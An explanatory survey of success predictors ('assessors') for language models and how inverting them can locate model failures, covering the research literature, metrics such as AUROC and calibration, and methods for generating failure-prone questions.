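# Inverting success predictors to find and explain language model failures

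## What a success predictor is and what it means to invert it

A success predictor is a model that estimates, before an artificial intelligence (AI) system runs on an input, whether the system will do well on it. Researchers build such predictors for language models, which produce text in response to text, because a model may solve a hard problem but miss an easy one in the same subject, and users cannot tell from its average test score which questions not to give it.

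Most people use a success predictor to decide whether to ask a language model a question. They give the predictor the question, and it estimates the probability that the language model will answer correctly. Inverting the predictor means starting from a probability, usually a low one, and searching for questions to which the predictor assigns it. Someone looking for a language model's failures can then search using the predictor, which is often small and takes little compute, and run the language model only to check the questions they find.

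The language model under study is the target model. An outcome is valid if it meets a stated standard. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which set out much of this vocabulary, gives correctness and safety as the clearest cases of validity and allows many others, from fairness to response time. In the simplest setting, validity V is 1 or 0. The predictor, which researchers call an assessor, is a separate learned model that estimates the probability of a valid outcome from a description x of the input. In *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark that scores language models and assessors in pairs, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) write the assessor as a function a: X → [0,1], where a(x) estimates P(V = 1 | x).

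### Where the idea comes from

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the assessor in *Training on the Test Set*. They objected that evaluators run a system on thousands of test items and then reduce the results to an average, which loses more useful information about how a system with profile π will behave in a new situation μ. They proposed training a second model, the assessor, on the test results to estimate R̂(r | π, μ), the probability of each result r given the system and the situation. The title refers to the machine learning rule against training a model on the items that will later test it. An assessor doesn't break this rule because it is a different model from the one that was tested. They end the abstract by proposing that every deployed AI system have its own assessor.

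Later that year Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built what they believed to be the first assessor for language models. Their target models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a family of Google models, tested on data-wrangling tasks such as rewriting a column of dates in a single format. Each training record had the three parts of the original definition. π held facts about the target model, such as its size. μ held the number of worked examples in the prompt and 54 yes-or-no features of each piece of text in it, such as whether the text contains digits, contains an at sign or starts with a lower-case letter. The result r was 1 if the output matched the right answer exactly and 0 otherwise. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, on about 194,000 of these records. Its estimates were nearly as good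 as the GPT-3 models' own confidence.

Every feature a success predictor uses must be available without running the target model. The correct answer cannot be a feature because, as *100 instances is all you need* (2024) notes, anyone who already had it would have no reason to ask the model. Many kinds of features meet these requirements. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) lists the raw text of the question, averages of numerical word representations, and ratings of how much of each ability a task demands.

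### Six cars

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses an imaginary case to explain why anyone would want this. Six AI systems, A to F, drive cars. All six have the same average validity, 62.5%, but they fail under different conditions, which vary by how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. A logistic function (an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability) predicts car A's success well from windingness alone, and car B's from fogginess alone. Predicting success for cars C and D takes both features. The failures of E and F follow some more complicated pattern, or none. The revised version, which Zhou, Casares and colleagues published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, keeps this case.

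A passenger about to set off asks the forward question of whether the trip will succeed, while the car's maker is more likely to ask the inverse question of which trips fail.

For car A, school algebra answers it. Let w be windingness on a scale from 0 to 10, and let the assessor be

a(w) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − cw)),

with c positive, so that success becomes less likely as the road winds more. Setting a(w) equal to some probability t and solving for w gives

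w = (b − ln(t / (1 − t))) / c.

With the invented values b = 12.5 and c = 2, the average predicted chance of success is 62.5% if roads are spread evenly over the scale. Setting t = 0.5 gives w = 6.25, and t = 0.1 gives w of about 7.35. So the assessor gives every road above 6.25 a less than 50% chance of success, and every road above 7.35 a less than 10% chance.

With car C, the same step leaves one equation with two unknowns. The solutions form a line across the grid, so a straight road in thick fog and a winding road in clear air can have the same probability of success. For E and F, there may be no formula to invert. If their failures had no pattern in these two features, the best predictor using only those features would return 62.5% everywhere. A search for trips with less than an even chance of success would then find none, even though the cars fail often. Inversion can only find failures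 that the assessor's features help predict.

In one sentence of a footnote, the 2023 paper *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests doing this deliberately. According to the footnote, worst-case or best-case journeys can be found by applying the predictor to a set or distribution of cases or, if the predictor is invertible, by calculating them "analytically or by optimisation". The algebra for car A is the analytic route, while optimisation means adjusting an input step by step until its predicted probability reaches the wanted value. Applying the predictor to a large set of cases and keeping those with the lowest scores answers the same question for the cases in that set, though it isn't strictly inversion. The paper only proposes inversion, and the four scenarios it works through, from game-playing agents to the scaling of language models, all run their predictors forwards.

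### The predicted-failure set

Stated generally, inversion starts from a threshold t and returns the predicted-failure set

F_t = {x : a(x) < t},

that is, all inputs to which the assessor gives a success probability below t. Its complement, {x : a(x) ≥ t}, holds the predicted successes. In the forward literature the complement gets most of the attention, because it marks out where a user can send questions with some confidence.

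The choice of threshold t depends on the purpose. Raising t can only add inputs to the set. A low threshold selects the few inputs on which failure looks nearly certain, while a higher one also includes many doubtful cases. In one test on data wrangling, Zhou and colleagues set t at 0.01 and rejected only the prompts that seemed almost sure to fail.

Inverting an assessor gives a set of inputs rather than a single one. A function has an ordinary inverse only if no two inputs share an output. An assessor gives each of an enormous number of possible texts a single number, so many texts get the same score, or scores too close for the difference to matter. Features add to the overlap. Two e-mail addresses with the same answers to all 54 yes-or-no questions get the same score from the data-wrangling assessor. An assessor that reads a question as the average of its word representations gives "the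 dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Inverting an assessor that uses such features yields a description in terms of those features, and a person or program must still write a text that fits it. Choosing one text from the set takes a further requirement, for instance that a real user might type it or that it stay close to a text already in hand.

F_t is also a set of predictions, so it matches the set of inputs on which the target model's success probability is really below t only to the extent that the assessor is right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* addresses this problem for the region of successes with a "validity envelope", the largest region in which expected validity is at least some level ω and the predictor's error is at most some level σ. The definition of F_t sets no limit on the assessor's error, so someone has to check a predicted failure by running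 the target model on the input and marking its answer. If the answer is wrong, the predicted failure is a confirmed failure.

Some mismatch would remain even with a flawless assessor, because many language models pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. An input with a true success probability of 0.3 belongs in F_0.5, yet the model will get it right about three times in ten, so one successful run is weak evidence that the assessor was wrong. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) describes the ideal assessor as one whose only remaining error comes from this randomness in the target system.

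### Neighbours of the assessor

Content filters and answer checkers also estimate validity, but they read the output first. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls such predictors reactive and those that work before the system runs anticipative, and it acknowledges that judging is easier once the output is available, especially for safety. Pacchiardi and colleagues still bar assessors in their benchmark from using outputs, because such an assessor avoids wasting computation on questions the target model will predictably fail, and because a persuasive wrong answer cannot affect its prediction. The distinction matters even more for inversion, because a filter scores an input and an output together. Inverting it gives pairs of a question and a harmful reply, but doesn't show whether the target model would ever give that reply to that question, which is what the inversion was meant to find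 out.

A language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. This confidence can predict success well, but getting it requires running the model, and the probabilities may not match actual success rates. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites evidence that training on human preferences, a standard step in making chatbots, made the match considerably worse.

A predictor that uses a model's activations, meaning the numbers inside the network, is a borderline case between the model's own confidence and an outside assessor. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues recorded the activations of open models after the model had read a question and before it had written a word. They fitted a linear probe, essentially a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict whether the coming answer would be right. Probes fitted on trivia questions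 also worked on other sets of factual questions, and did better than the models' stated confidence. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses the same kind of probe, and *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses it to predict whether a program will pass a set of automatic tests.

Pacchiardi and colleagues count such probes as assessors because the probes use the input's effect on the model but never the model's output. That definition seems right, though inverting a probe requires access to the target model's internals and a partial run of the model for every candidate. In the study of code, prompt length alone predicted success better than chance. Inverting any kind of assessor that had learned only length would produce prompts of a certain length and give very little insight.

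An assessor predicts whether the target model's output will be valid, not what the output will be. These are different problems, and either can be easy while the other is hard. In the journal version of the driving paper, Zhou and colleagues imagine a system that is meant to sort complaints among five departments but sends them all to the fourth. Its output is perfectly predictable, but only 15% of the complaints belong there, and a predictor would have to learn to sort complaints itself to identify them. If a system instead always picks a wrong department, we can know that its output will be invalid without being able to predict which department it will pick.

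*Would this change your answer?* (2026) is recent work on the output side of this line. Its predictor, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, receives a transcript and a claim about how the target model would behave if the situation were different, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. This estimate doesn't depend on any standard of correctness or safety. The paper also notes that anyone with access to the target model could simply run the altered case. The same is true of every candidate that an inverted assessor finds.

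### Two uses for the set

Red-teaming means trying to find inputs on which a system fails or does harm before users or attackers do. A red-teamer with an inverted assessor takes candidate inputs from the predicted-failure set and runs the target model on each.

The approach predates the term "assessor". *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) called the task "failure search" and guided it with a learned estimate of the probability that an agent (a system that acts in an environment) would fail from given starting conditions.

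A counterfactual explanation accounts for an outcome by giving a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. For example, the explanation might be that a model got a sum wrong because the numbers were written in words, and would have got it right with digits. With an inverted assessor, the explainer starts from an input in the predicted-failure set and looks for the nearest input outside it.

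"Validity" has a different meaning in the literature on counterfactual explanations. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, calls a counterfactual x′ valid if the model's prediction for x′ differs from its prediction for the original input x, or b(x′) ≠ b(x). *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses the word in the same way and has a separate criterion for how small the change is. An edit that turns a correct answer into a wrong one can therefore be a valid counterfactual even though the outcome is invalid in the assessor's sense.

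## How well predictors anticipate language model success

Inversion works only as well as the assessor predicts success. Given one question the language model answered correctly and one it got wrong, a good assessor gives the first a higher probability of success more than 80% of the time, if the questions are like those in the assessor's training data. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the same assessor does noticeably worse, and some assessors do no better than chance.

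### What assessors read

Many assessors take as input an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried four kinds in PredictaBoard, from simple counts of short sequences to the output of an OpenAI model. A standard classifier then learns which lists tend to go with failure. A small language model can instead be trained to return a probability directly from the question's text.

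A demand profile replaces the question's text with ratings. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduces ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method with 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge, where levels 1 to 5 run roughly from elementary school to graduate study. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it requires. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

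OpenAI's GPT-4o applied every rubric to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, reasoning step by step before giving each level. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 questions by hand. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

The linear probes described earlier read the target model's activations instead.

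### How to score an assessor

Suppose an assessor makes these predictions for five questions, and the target model then answers them.

| Question | Predicted chance of success | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.8 | right |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.4 | right |
| E | 0.2 | wrong |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well predictions rank successes above failures. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success got the higher prediction. Three successes and two failures make six pairs, and the assessor ranks all but the pair D and C correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

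The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In this example it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.162, while predicting the average success rate of 0.6 every time would score 0.24. That baseline changes with the target model's average success rate, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also report Winkler's score, which rescales the Brier score so that the constant prediction gets 0 and a perfect assessor gets 1.

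An assessor can rank questions well and still give the wrong probabilities. If we halve all five predictions, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but the Brier score rises to about 0.28, worse than the constant prediction. The assessor is then badly calibrated. If an assessor is well calibrated, the target model correctly answers about 70% of the questions predicted at 0.7. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bands and averages the gap between prediction and success rate, weighting each band by its size. If the target model correctly answers 80% of 100 questions predicted at 0.9 and 30% of 300 questions predicted at 0.3, the ECE is (100 × 0.1 + 300 × 0) / 400 = 0.025.

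Inversion needs both ranking and calibration, because ranking determines which questions a search reaches first and calibration determines what a threshold means. Only D and E fall below 0.5 with the original predictions, but all five questions do after the predictions are halved.

The accuracy-rejection curve scores the target model and the assessor together. If the model answers all five questions, it gets 60% right. Refusing E raises its accuracy to 75%, refusing D as well lowers it to 67%, and refusing C too raises it to 100%. A user who tolerates at most 20% errors can therefore ask only A and B, which make up 40% of the questions. PredictaBoard calls this share the predictably valid region. PredictaBoard doesn't rank model-assessor pairs by the assessor's score alone, because a language model that always fails is perfectly predictable and would win.

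Someone looking for failures cares about the other end of this curve, the questions that the user refuses. Of the two questions with predictions below 0.5, only E is a confirmed failure. None of the standard scores directly measures the proportion of low-prediction questions that are failures, though readers can sometimes calculate it from published results.

### GPT-3 and data wrangling

In the 2022 data-wrangling study, Zhou and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 to reject 5,340 of the GPT-3 models' test prompts, over a fifth of the total. The models had failed on 5,114 of these, which was 46% of all their failures. They had answered the other 226 correctly, which was about 1.6% of all their correct answers (about 1.5% in the paper).

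About 96% of the prompts in this predicted-failure set were real failures, a very good yield for a search. The language model succeeded on the other 4%, more than four times the predicted rate, since the assessor's predicted probability of success was below 1% for every prompt. The assessor was therefore overconfident at the low end of its range, which is the range inversion uses to find failures.

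Across the four GPT-3 models, the assessor reached an AUROC of 0.916, against 0.929 for the models' own confidence in their finished answers. Its Brier score was 0.135, against 0.110 for the models' confidence, and most of that gap came from calibration. The assessor was also far smaller than the language models. Each prediction took around 1,450 simple comparisons, so a search could make a great many predictions.

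Some of this accuracy would be of little use to someone inverting the assessor. The training data pooled 26 target models of very different sizes, and AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.865 when Zhou and colleagues removed the features that distinguished the models. Model size would not help an assessor for a single target model. Success also depended heavily on the number of worked examples in the prompt. In earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite, the largest GPT-3 model got 56% right with one example and almost 90% with ten. The assessor could easily infer the number of examples from its features, so part of its score may come from distinguishing short prompts from long ones. Inverting it might then mostly yield prompts that fail for the unsurprising reason that they have too few examples.

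### PredictaBoard

PredictaBoard, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, is a harder test. It uses the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The researchers trained 12 assessors for each model, one for each combination of the four kinds of embedding and three classifiers, which gave 492 model-assessor pairs.

Most of these assessors did only slightly better or worse than guessing, though a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. Small language models trained to predict another model's success did no better, and the main results exclude them. When 80% of accepted answers had to be correct, the best pairs of assessor and target model still accepted a good share of the questions, partly because the best target model got 75% right without an assessor. At 90% the share dropped sharply, and above 95% it was close to zero for every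 pair.

The researchers then tested the assessors out of distribution on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks not used in training. Results were worse, especially for calibration, and the pairs that had done best on MMLU-Pro were no longer the best. An assessor's score on familiar questions is therefore a poor basis for choosing one to search unfamiliar questions.

Target models with low accuracy were also harder to predict. For these models, the simplest word counts gave better assessors than OpenAI's embeddings, which suggests that the richer features let the classifier memorise incidental details of the training questions. For accurate models, the embeddings gave better assessors.

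Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the worst mistakes of an assessor for a version of GPT-4o. The questions that the assessor scored lowest but GPT-4o got right were very long, and many were about law or engineering. The questions that the assessor scored highest but GPT-4o got wrong were short, and many looked easy. They attribute these mismatches to GPT-4o and consider the assessor's estimates reasonable. That seems generous if the goal is to find failures, because a red-teamer would most like to find the ones on short, easy-looking questions, and inverting this assessor would produce long legal questions instead.

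### ADeLe on unfamiliar tasks

The ADeLe study, published in *Nature* in 2026, compared assessors with different inputs on the same questions and outcomes. It covered 15 language models, from an early 1.3-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. For each model, the researchers trained three assessors: a random forest given only the 19 demand numbers, a random forest given averaged word embeddings, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on the text of the questions.

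The assessor was tested on three kinds of questions: new questions from tasks it had trained on, questions from tasks left out of its training, and questions from benchmarks left out entirely. The averages are from the March 2025 preprint, which gives more weight to the more accurate target models.

| Test | Demand profile: AUROC (ECE) | Embeddings: AUROC (ECE) | Fine-tuned Llama: AUROC (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
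| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the 19 numbers were as good as those from a language model reading the whole question, and better calibrated. The two approaches differed more on unfamiliar tasks. For GPT-4o, the embedding assessor's score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.40 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A score below 0.5 means that the ranking is backwards more often than not, so searching for this assessor's lowest predictions would tend to lead away from GPT-4o's failures.

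Predictions from the demand profile stayed accurate for GPT-4o, scoring 0.88, 0.85 and 0.83 on the three tests, but became less accurate for o1, falling from 0.85 to 0.71. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* attributes the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and to training data that covered too few combinations of demands. It hypothesizes that broader data would make predictions on new tasks as accurate as those on familiar ones.

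Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting success on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The preprint's tables give AUROC and ECE, not accuracy, and GPT-4o's 0.88 in those tables is an AUROC on familiar tasks. Even if the 88% figure is correct, it should be compared with a baseline of 71%, the accuracy of always predicting success, since GPT-4o answered that share of the questions correctly.

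An assessor can also have a good average score and still find few of a model's failures. The calibration plots in the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* show how many questions fell in each band of predictions on familiar tasks. The demand-profile assessor gave o1 less than an even chance of success on 1,296 of the 16,108 questions, and less than one chance in ten on only two. Yet o1 failed on roughly 2,500. If the predictions are as well calibrated as the plots suggest, o1 failed on about 800 of those 1,296 questions, which is about a third of all its failures. By the same estimate, the assessor would find about 2,900 of GPT-4o's 4,600 failures, or a little over 60%. The assessor therefore predicted fewer failures for o1, the better model, and found a smaller share of the failures o1 had.

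The supplement also reports that using only six of the 19 ratings lowered accuracy by just 0.01 to 0.03 on average. The six include logical reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics, and how far a question requires the model to judge what it does and doesn't know. An assessor still predicted fairly well when given only the ratings for how unusual, laborious and guessable a question was. Part of ADeLe's predictive accuracy therefore comes from the way test writers build questions. Turning a multiple-choice question into an open one makes it harder to guess, and putting ten sums in one exercise gives the model more chances to make a mistake. An inverted assessor could find both kinds of failure without identifying any ability that the target model lacks.

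The questions were also cleaner than those a deployed model would receive. The researchers removed questions that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, and then about 12% of the rest because two automatic graders did not clearly agree. This makes the scores easier to interpret but may also make them higher than they would be on questions from real users.

### Models' forecasts of their own success

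Target models can also forecast their own success. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The forecasts were satisfactory on familiar tasks but less reliable on new ones, much like those of outside assessors.

The evidence is mixed on whether an outside assessor predicts a model's success better than the model's own judgement does. The supplement to the ADeLe study reports that it does, and Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which assessors outperformed the models' confidence on more than 100 tasks. But in the data-wrangling study, GPT-3's confidence was the slightly better predictor. GPT-3 had an advantage in that comparison because it had already produced its answer, while the assessor had seen only the prompt.

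The activation probes in *No Answer Needed* are a fairer comparison because they also predict success before the model answers. They beat the models' stated confidence, so a model's activations can hold information about whether it will succeed that its stated confidence leaves out. People do worse than either method. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a forecasting game in which players were only marginally better than chance at predicting GPT-4's success.

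### Randomness and missed patterns

Randomness in the target model prevents even a flawless assessor from scoring perfectly, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the assessor has missed a pattern.

Suppose a target model has a 90% chance of answering each of half its questions correctly, and a 50% chance on each of the rest. An assessor that gave exactly these probabilities would be flawless, but its AUROC would be only about 0.74, because many of the outcomes are random. If the model instead always got a given question right or always got it wrong, an assessor with the same AUROC would have missed a great deal about the model.

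The ADeLe results partly separate the target models' randomness from the assessor's failures. Each target model's answers were the same in all three tests, so its randomness can't explain why the demand-profile assessor's score fell from 0.84 to 0.75. That drop must come from patterns the assessor failed to learn without examples from the same benchmark. It is unknown how much of the gap between 0.84 and 1 is due to randomness. The supplement lists several possible causes, including lucky guesses, memorised questions and target models that vary from run to run. Mistakes by the automatic graders and raters also lower the score, according to the supplement.

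Whether a failure looks random also depends on the assessor's input. Two wordings of a question can get the same demand ratings but different answers from the target model. The difference looks random to an assessor given only the ratings, but one given the text might learn to predict it. Running the target model many times on one fixed wording helps separate chance from patterns the assessor missed. For example, if the assessor predicts a 70% chance of success and the model fails all 20 runs, the assessor has missed something that affects the model's success on that wording.

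### Agents and long tasks

These results come mostly from single questions whose answers are easy to mark. Language models increasingly work as agents on multi-step tasks, for which there is much less evidence. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a 2024 report by Bansal and colleagues that people couldn't reliably anticipate a software-engineering agent's failures. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* acknowledges that few of ADeLe's questions resemble an agent's work.

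Success on long tasks is likely to be harder to predict because errors in estimating the success rate of each step compound. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 67% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time. An error of three percentage points in the per-step estimate therefore becomes an error of about 31 points for the task. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, which reduces this effect, but the assessor must then predict those repairs too.

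### What each input means for inversion

Pacchiardi and colleagues list invertibility among the properties that a later version of their benchmark could test. They define an assessor as invertible if someone can use it to generate inputs, within given constraints, on which the target model's performance exceeds a chosen score. They didn't measure invertibility for any of their 492 pairs, so we have to estimate it from accuracy and what we know about each kind of input.

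Inverting a demand profile might give an easily read description, such as "graduate-level mathematics, with a good deal of irrelevant information to ignore". The profile also suggests why the target model fails. For each demand, ADeLe gives a model an ability level, which is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A demand well above that level may explain the failure. But the description is too coarse to identify which wording will make the model fail. Checking candidate questions also isn't cheap, because GPT-4o has to rate each new question on 18 rubrics. If the target model costs about as much to run as GPT-4o, asking it the question directly would be cheaper.

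Embeddings and activations can distinguish two wordings that have the same demand profile, and activations also reflect how the target model processed the text. But inverting a predictor that uses them produces a long list of numbers with no plain meaning, and there may be no sensible question that matches it. Embeddings also gave the least reliable predictions on ADeLe's unfamiliar benchmarks, and a search for new kinds of failure would need reliable predictions on unfamiliar questions.

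## Methods for turning a predictor into a generator of inputs

There are four main ways to produce a question that matches a target probability of success. The first is to score a large pool of existing questions and keep those with the lowest predictions. The second is to calculate which demands would lower the prediction to the target, then write a question with those demands. The third is to edit one question repeatedly, keeping the edits that move the prediction toward the target. The fourth is to build a generator designed from the start to produce questions with the target prediction.

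Confirming a failure with any of these methods requires a correct answer to compare with the model's. Existing test questions come with one, but new questions may not, and this causes much of the difficulty in generating them.

### Scoring a pool of existing questions

The tester collects questions with known answers, runs the assessor on each, and gives them to the target model in order of predicted success, starting with the lowest and stopping at any point. Any type of assessor will work, because the tester doesn't have to solve an equation. The assessor only needs to rank questions well, since the tester uses only the order of its scores.

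Suppose a pool holds 100,000 questions and the target model fails on 5% of them. Testing 1,000 at random would find about 50 failures. Alternatively, a small assessor can be run on all 100,000 questions to select the 1,000 with the lowest predicted success. If the target model fails on 40% of those, testing them finds 400 failures.

Sorting a pool of questions can't find a failure that the pool doesn't contain. A kind of failure that affects one question in a million will probably be missing from a pool of 100,000. A tester can enlarge the pool by having a language model write more questions, but nobody knows the correct answers to the new ones.

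An alternative to using an assessor is to ask a language model how hard each question is. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tried this with questions from a large reading and writing test. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reached an agreement of 0.578 with the test's difficulty levels, on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All the models had trouble with hard questions, and the newer GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) reports more favourable results on questions from ENEM, a national exam in Brazil. The models' ratings put the questions in a usable order, although the ratings' overall level and spread needed correcting. The paper recommends language models for cheap screening but warns against treating them as reliable judges of difficulty.

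Both results concern difficulty for students, but a question that students find hard may be easy for a language model. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tests for this mismatch by treating a group of language models as synthetic students and estimating difficulty from their answers. An assessor trained on the target model's own results avoids the mismatch.

A pool can also supply questions with particular demands. *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings on 16 cognitive demands to pick a small set of questions that represents a whole benchmark. A tester could use similar ratings to find an existing question close to a desired demand profile, along with its correct answer.

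### Solving for a demand profile

If the assessor reads demand ratings, the tester can calculate which ratings give the wanted probability. Take an invented assessor with two inputs, a reasoning demand r and a knowledge demand k, each on a scale from 0 to 5:

a(r, k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(6 − r − 0.5k)).

For a question with r = 3 and k = 2, the bracket is 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, so the predicted chance of success is 0.88. The prediction is 0.5 when the bracket is zero, which happens when r + 0.5k = 6. For this question r + 0.5k is 4, so the tester has to raise that sum by 2.

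The tester can reach the line r + 0.5k = 6 by raising reasoning alone by two levels, to r = 5. Raising knowledge alone would take four levels, to k = 6, which is off the scale. If the tester may change both, the shortest move is at right angles to the line and raises r by twice as much as k. Raising r by s and k by 0.5s adds 1.25s to the sum r + 0.5k, which must rise by 2, so s = 2/1.25 = 1.6. The shortest move therefore adds 1.6 to reasoning and 0.8 to knowledge, giving the profile (4.6, 2.8). But rubrics like ADeLe's assign whole levels, so no question can have that profile.

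| Change to the question at (3, 2) | New profile | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 0.88 |
| One level of reasoning | (4, 2) | 0.73 |
| Three levels of knowledge, the most the scale allows | (3, 5) | 0.62 |
| Two levels of reasoning | (5, 2) | 0.50 |
| One level of reasoning and two of knowledge | (4, 4) | 0.50 |
| Two levels of reasoning and one of knowledge | (5, 3) | 0.38 |

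Among whole-level profiles, (5, 2) is the nearest with a prediction of 0.5, but that is exactly the threshold, so it falls outside the predicted-failure set F_0.5. The nearest profile inside the set is (5, 3). Only four of the 36 profiles are in the set, and the lowest prediction is 0.18, at (5, 5). A tester who asked this assessor for questions with less than a 10% predicted chance of success would get none, however often the target model failed.

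The same calculation can find changes that raise predicted success. A question at (5, 4) has a predicted success of 0.27. To raise this to 0.88, the sum r + 0.5k must fall from 7 to 4. Removing the knowledge demand entirely isn't enough, because the prediction at (5, 0) is only 0.73. Cutting reasoning by three levels, to (2, 4), is enough, and so is cutting both demands by two levels, to (3, 2). Which change is smaller depends on how we measure it. The first is smaller in total levels changed (3 versus 4), but the second is smaller in straight-line distance (2.83 versus 3). Both measures treat a level of reasoning as equal to a level of knowledge, and the assessor's predictions don't show whether that is reasonable.

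The same algebra works for more demands. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* includes a logistic regression assessor with the same form as the invented one and a weight for each demand. If w is the list of weights and the bracket has to fall by c, the shortest change to the demands is cw / (w · w), where w · w is the sum of the squared weights. A random forest has no such formula, because its predictions change in jumps. The tester can instead try profiles one by one, but 18 demands with six levels each make about 100 trillion combinations. Six demands make only 46,656, which a computer can score quickly.

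In a logistic assessor, a low demand of one kind offsets a high demand of another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the main ADeLe paper, gives an example in which it doesn't. A system has abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task makes the matching demands at levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The paper predicts failure because the second demand exceeds the second ability, even though the system easily meets the others. Under that rule, inversion means raising any one demand above the matching ability, and lowering the other demands would not prevent failure. A tester who inverts a logistic assessor when the target model follows this rule will wrongly expect low demands to offset a high one.

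The tester also has to limit which demands may change. An unrestricted search may make the task longer or the answer harder to guess, since those ratings predict failure too. Holding those ratings fixed forces the search to change the demands for reasoning or knowledge instead. Some profiles will not match any possible question. It is hard to imagine a task that requires advanced reasoning about other people's beliefs but almost no understanding of language, yet an assessor will still give that combination a probability.

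### Writing a question that has the profile

The assessor's prediction for a profile applies only to a question that has that profile, and a language model may not produce one in a single attempt. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation*, Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) had language models write reading passages with multiple-choice options to match specified values of six features, including vocabulary level, sentence length and reasoning complexity. When prompted once with all the requirements, the models often missed some of them, even OpenAI's GPT-5.

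Their own system, MAFIG, works in a loop. One language model drafts five candidates. Evaluators, some ordinary programs and others language models, measure each feature and list the violations. A planner chooses what to fix and passes instructions either to an editor or to a component that replaces words using a graded vocabulary list. The system then measures the result again, for up to 20 rounds on the passage and 100 on the options. In the end, 92.29% of the questions met every requirement.

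Hwang and colleagues also found in early trials that the editor inaccurately reported features of its own text, such as sentence length. These reports misled the planner, so they stopped the editor from sending them. A tester who wants a question with a given demand profile should therefore have a separate rater apply the rubrics to the finished text, then run the assessor again on those ratings. ADeLe's demands will probably be harder to hit than MAFIG's features, because a program can't measure levels of reasoning the way it can count words in a sentence.

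The 92% figure measures how well the questions met the requirements, not whether anyone got them wrong. Hwang and colleagues chose their eight difficulty levels by asking a language model which of two questions was harder, and evaluated the results with language models and human experts. Experts can misjudge how people will do on a question. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites studies in which students sometimes scored lower on questions written by language models than the experts' favourable reviews would suggest.

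### Making sure the answer is correct

An incorrect answer key makes a correct response look like a failure. A tester searching for failures will therefore accumulate questions with incorrect keys, which provide no information about the target model.

A program can compute the answers to arithmetic and many programming tasks, but answers to other tasks have to be checked. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a system that writes English questions for a whole school curriculum. A language model drafts each question, then acts as a hostile reviewer under a second prompt. In that role, it substitutes every listed answer into the question and checks each factual claim in the explanation. The system produced 65,735 questions over three weeks of development, but no attempt to improve the fill-in-the-blank questions brought them up to standard. Their answer keys have to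 list every acceptable answer and nothing else, which is difficult when several words might fit the gap.

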